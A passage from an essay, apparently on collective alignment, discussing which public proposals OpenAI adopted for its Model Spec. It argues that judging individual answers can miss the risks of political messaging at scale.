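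OpenAI adopted some of the proposals. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the work by the consultancy OwnYourAI, one change made clear that models may write political content for a broad audience about any politician, party or campaign, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. Many participants wanted models to tailor political content more closely to its audience, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more work on safeguards.

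Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) had described smaller steps towards public input. OpenAI has since said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in collective alignment, but it doesn't appear to have published results from a second round.

The decision about political content shows why asking for reasons may not be enough. Participants judged individual answers, and a message tailored to one voter may look harmless, but the risk comes from a model writing millions of them. People explaining how they ranked four answers have little reason to think about that scale, just as the folder user wouldn't think about her daily limit on interruptions when she sees a single deletion. OpenAI could have asked participants whether they would still want the model to write such messages if every political campaign used it.
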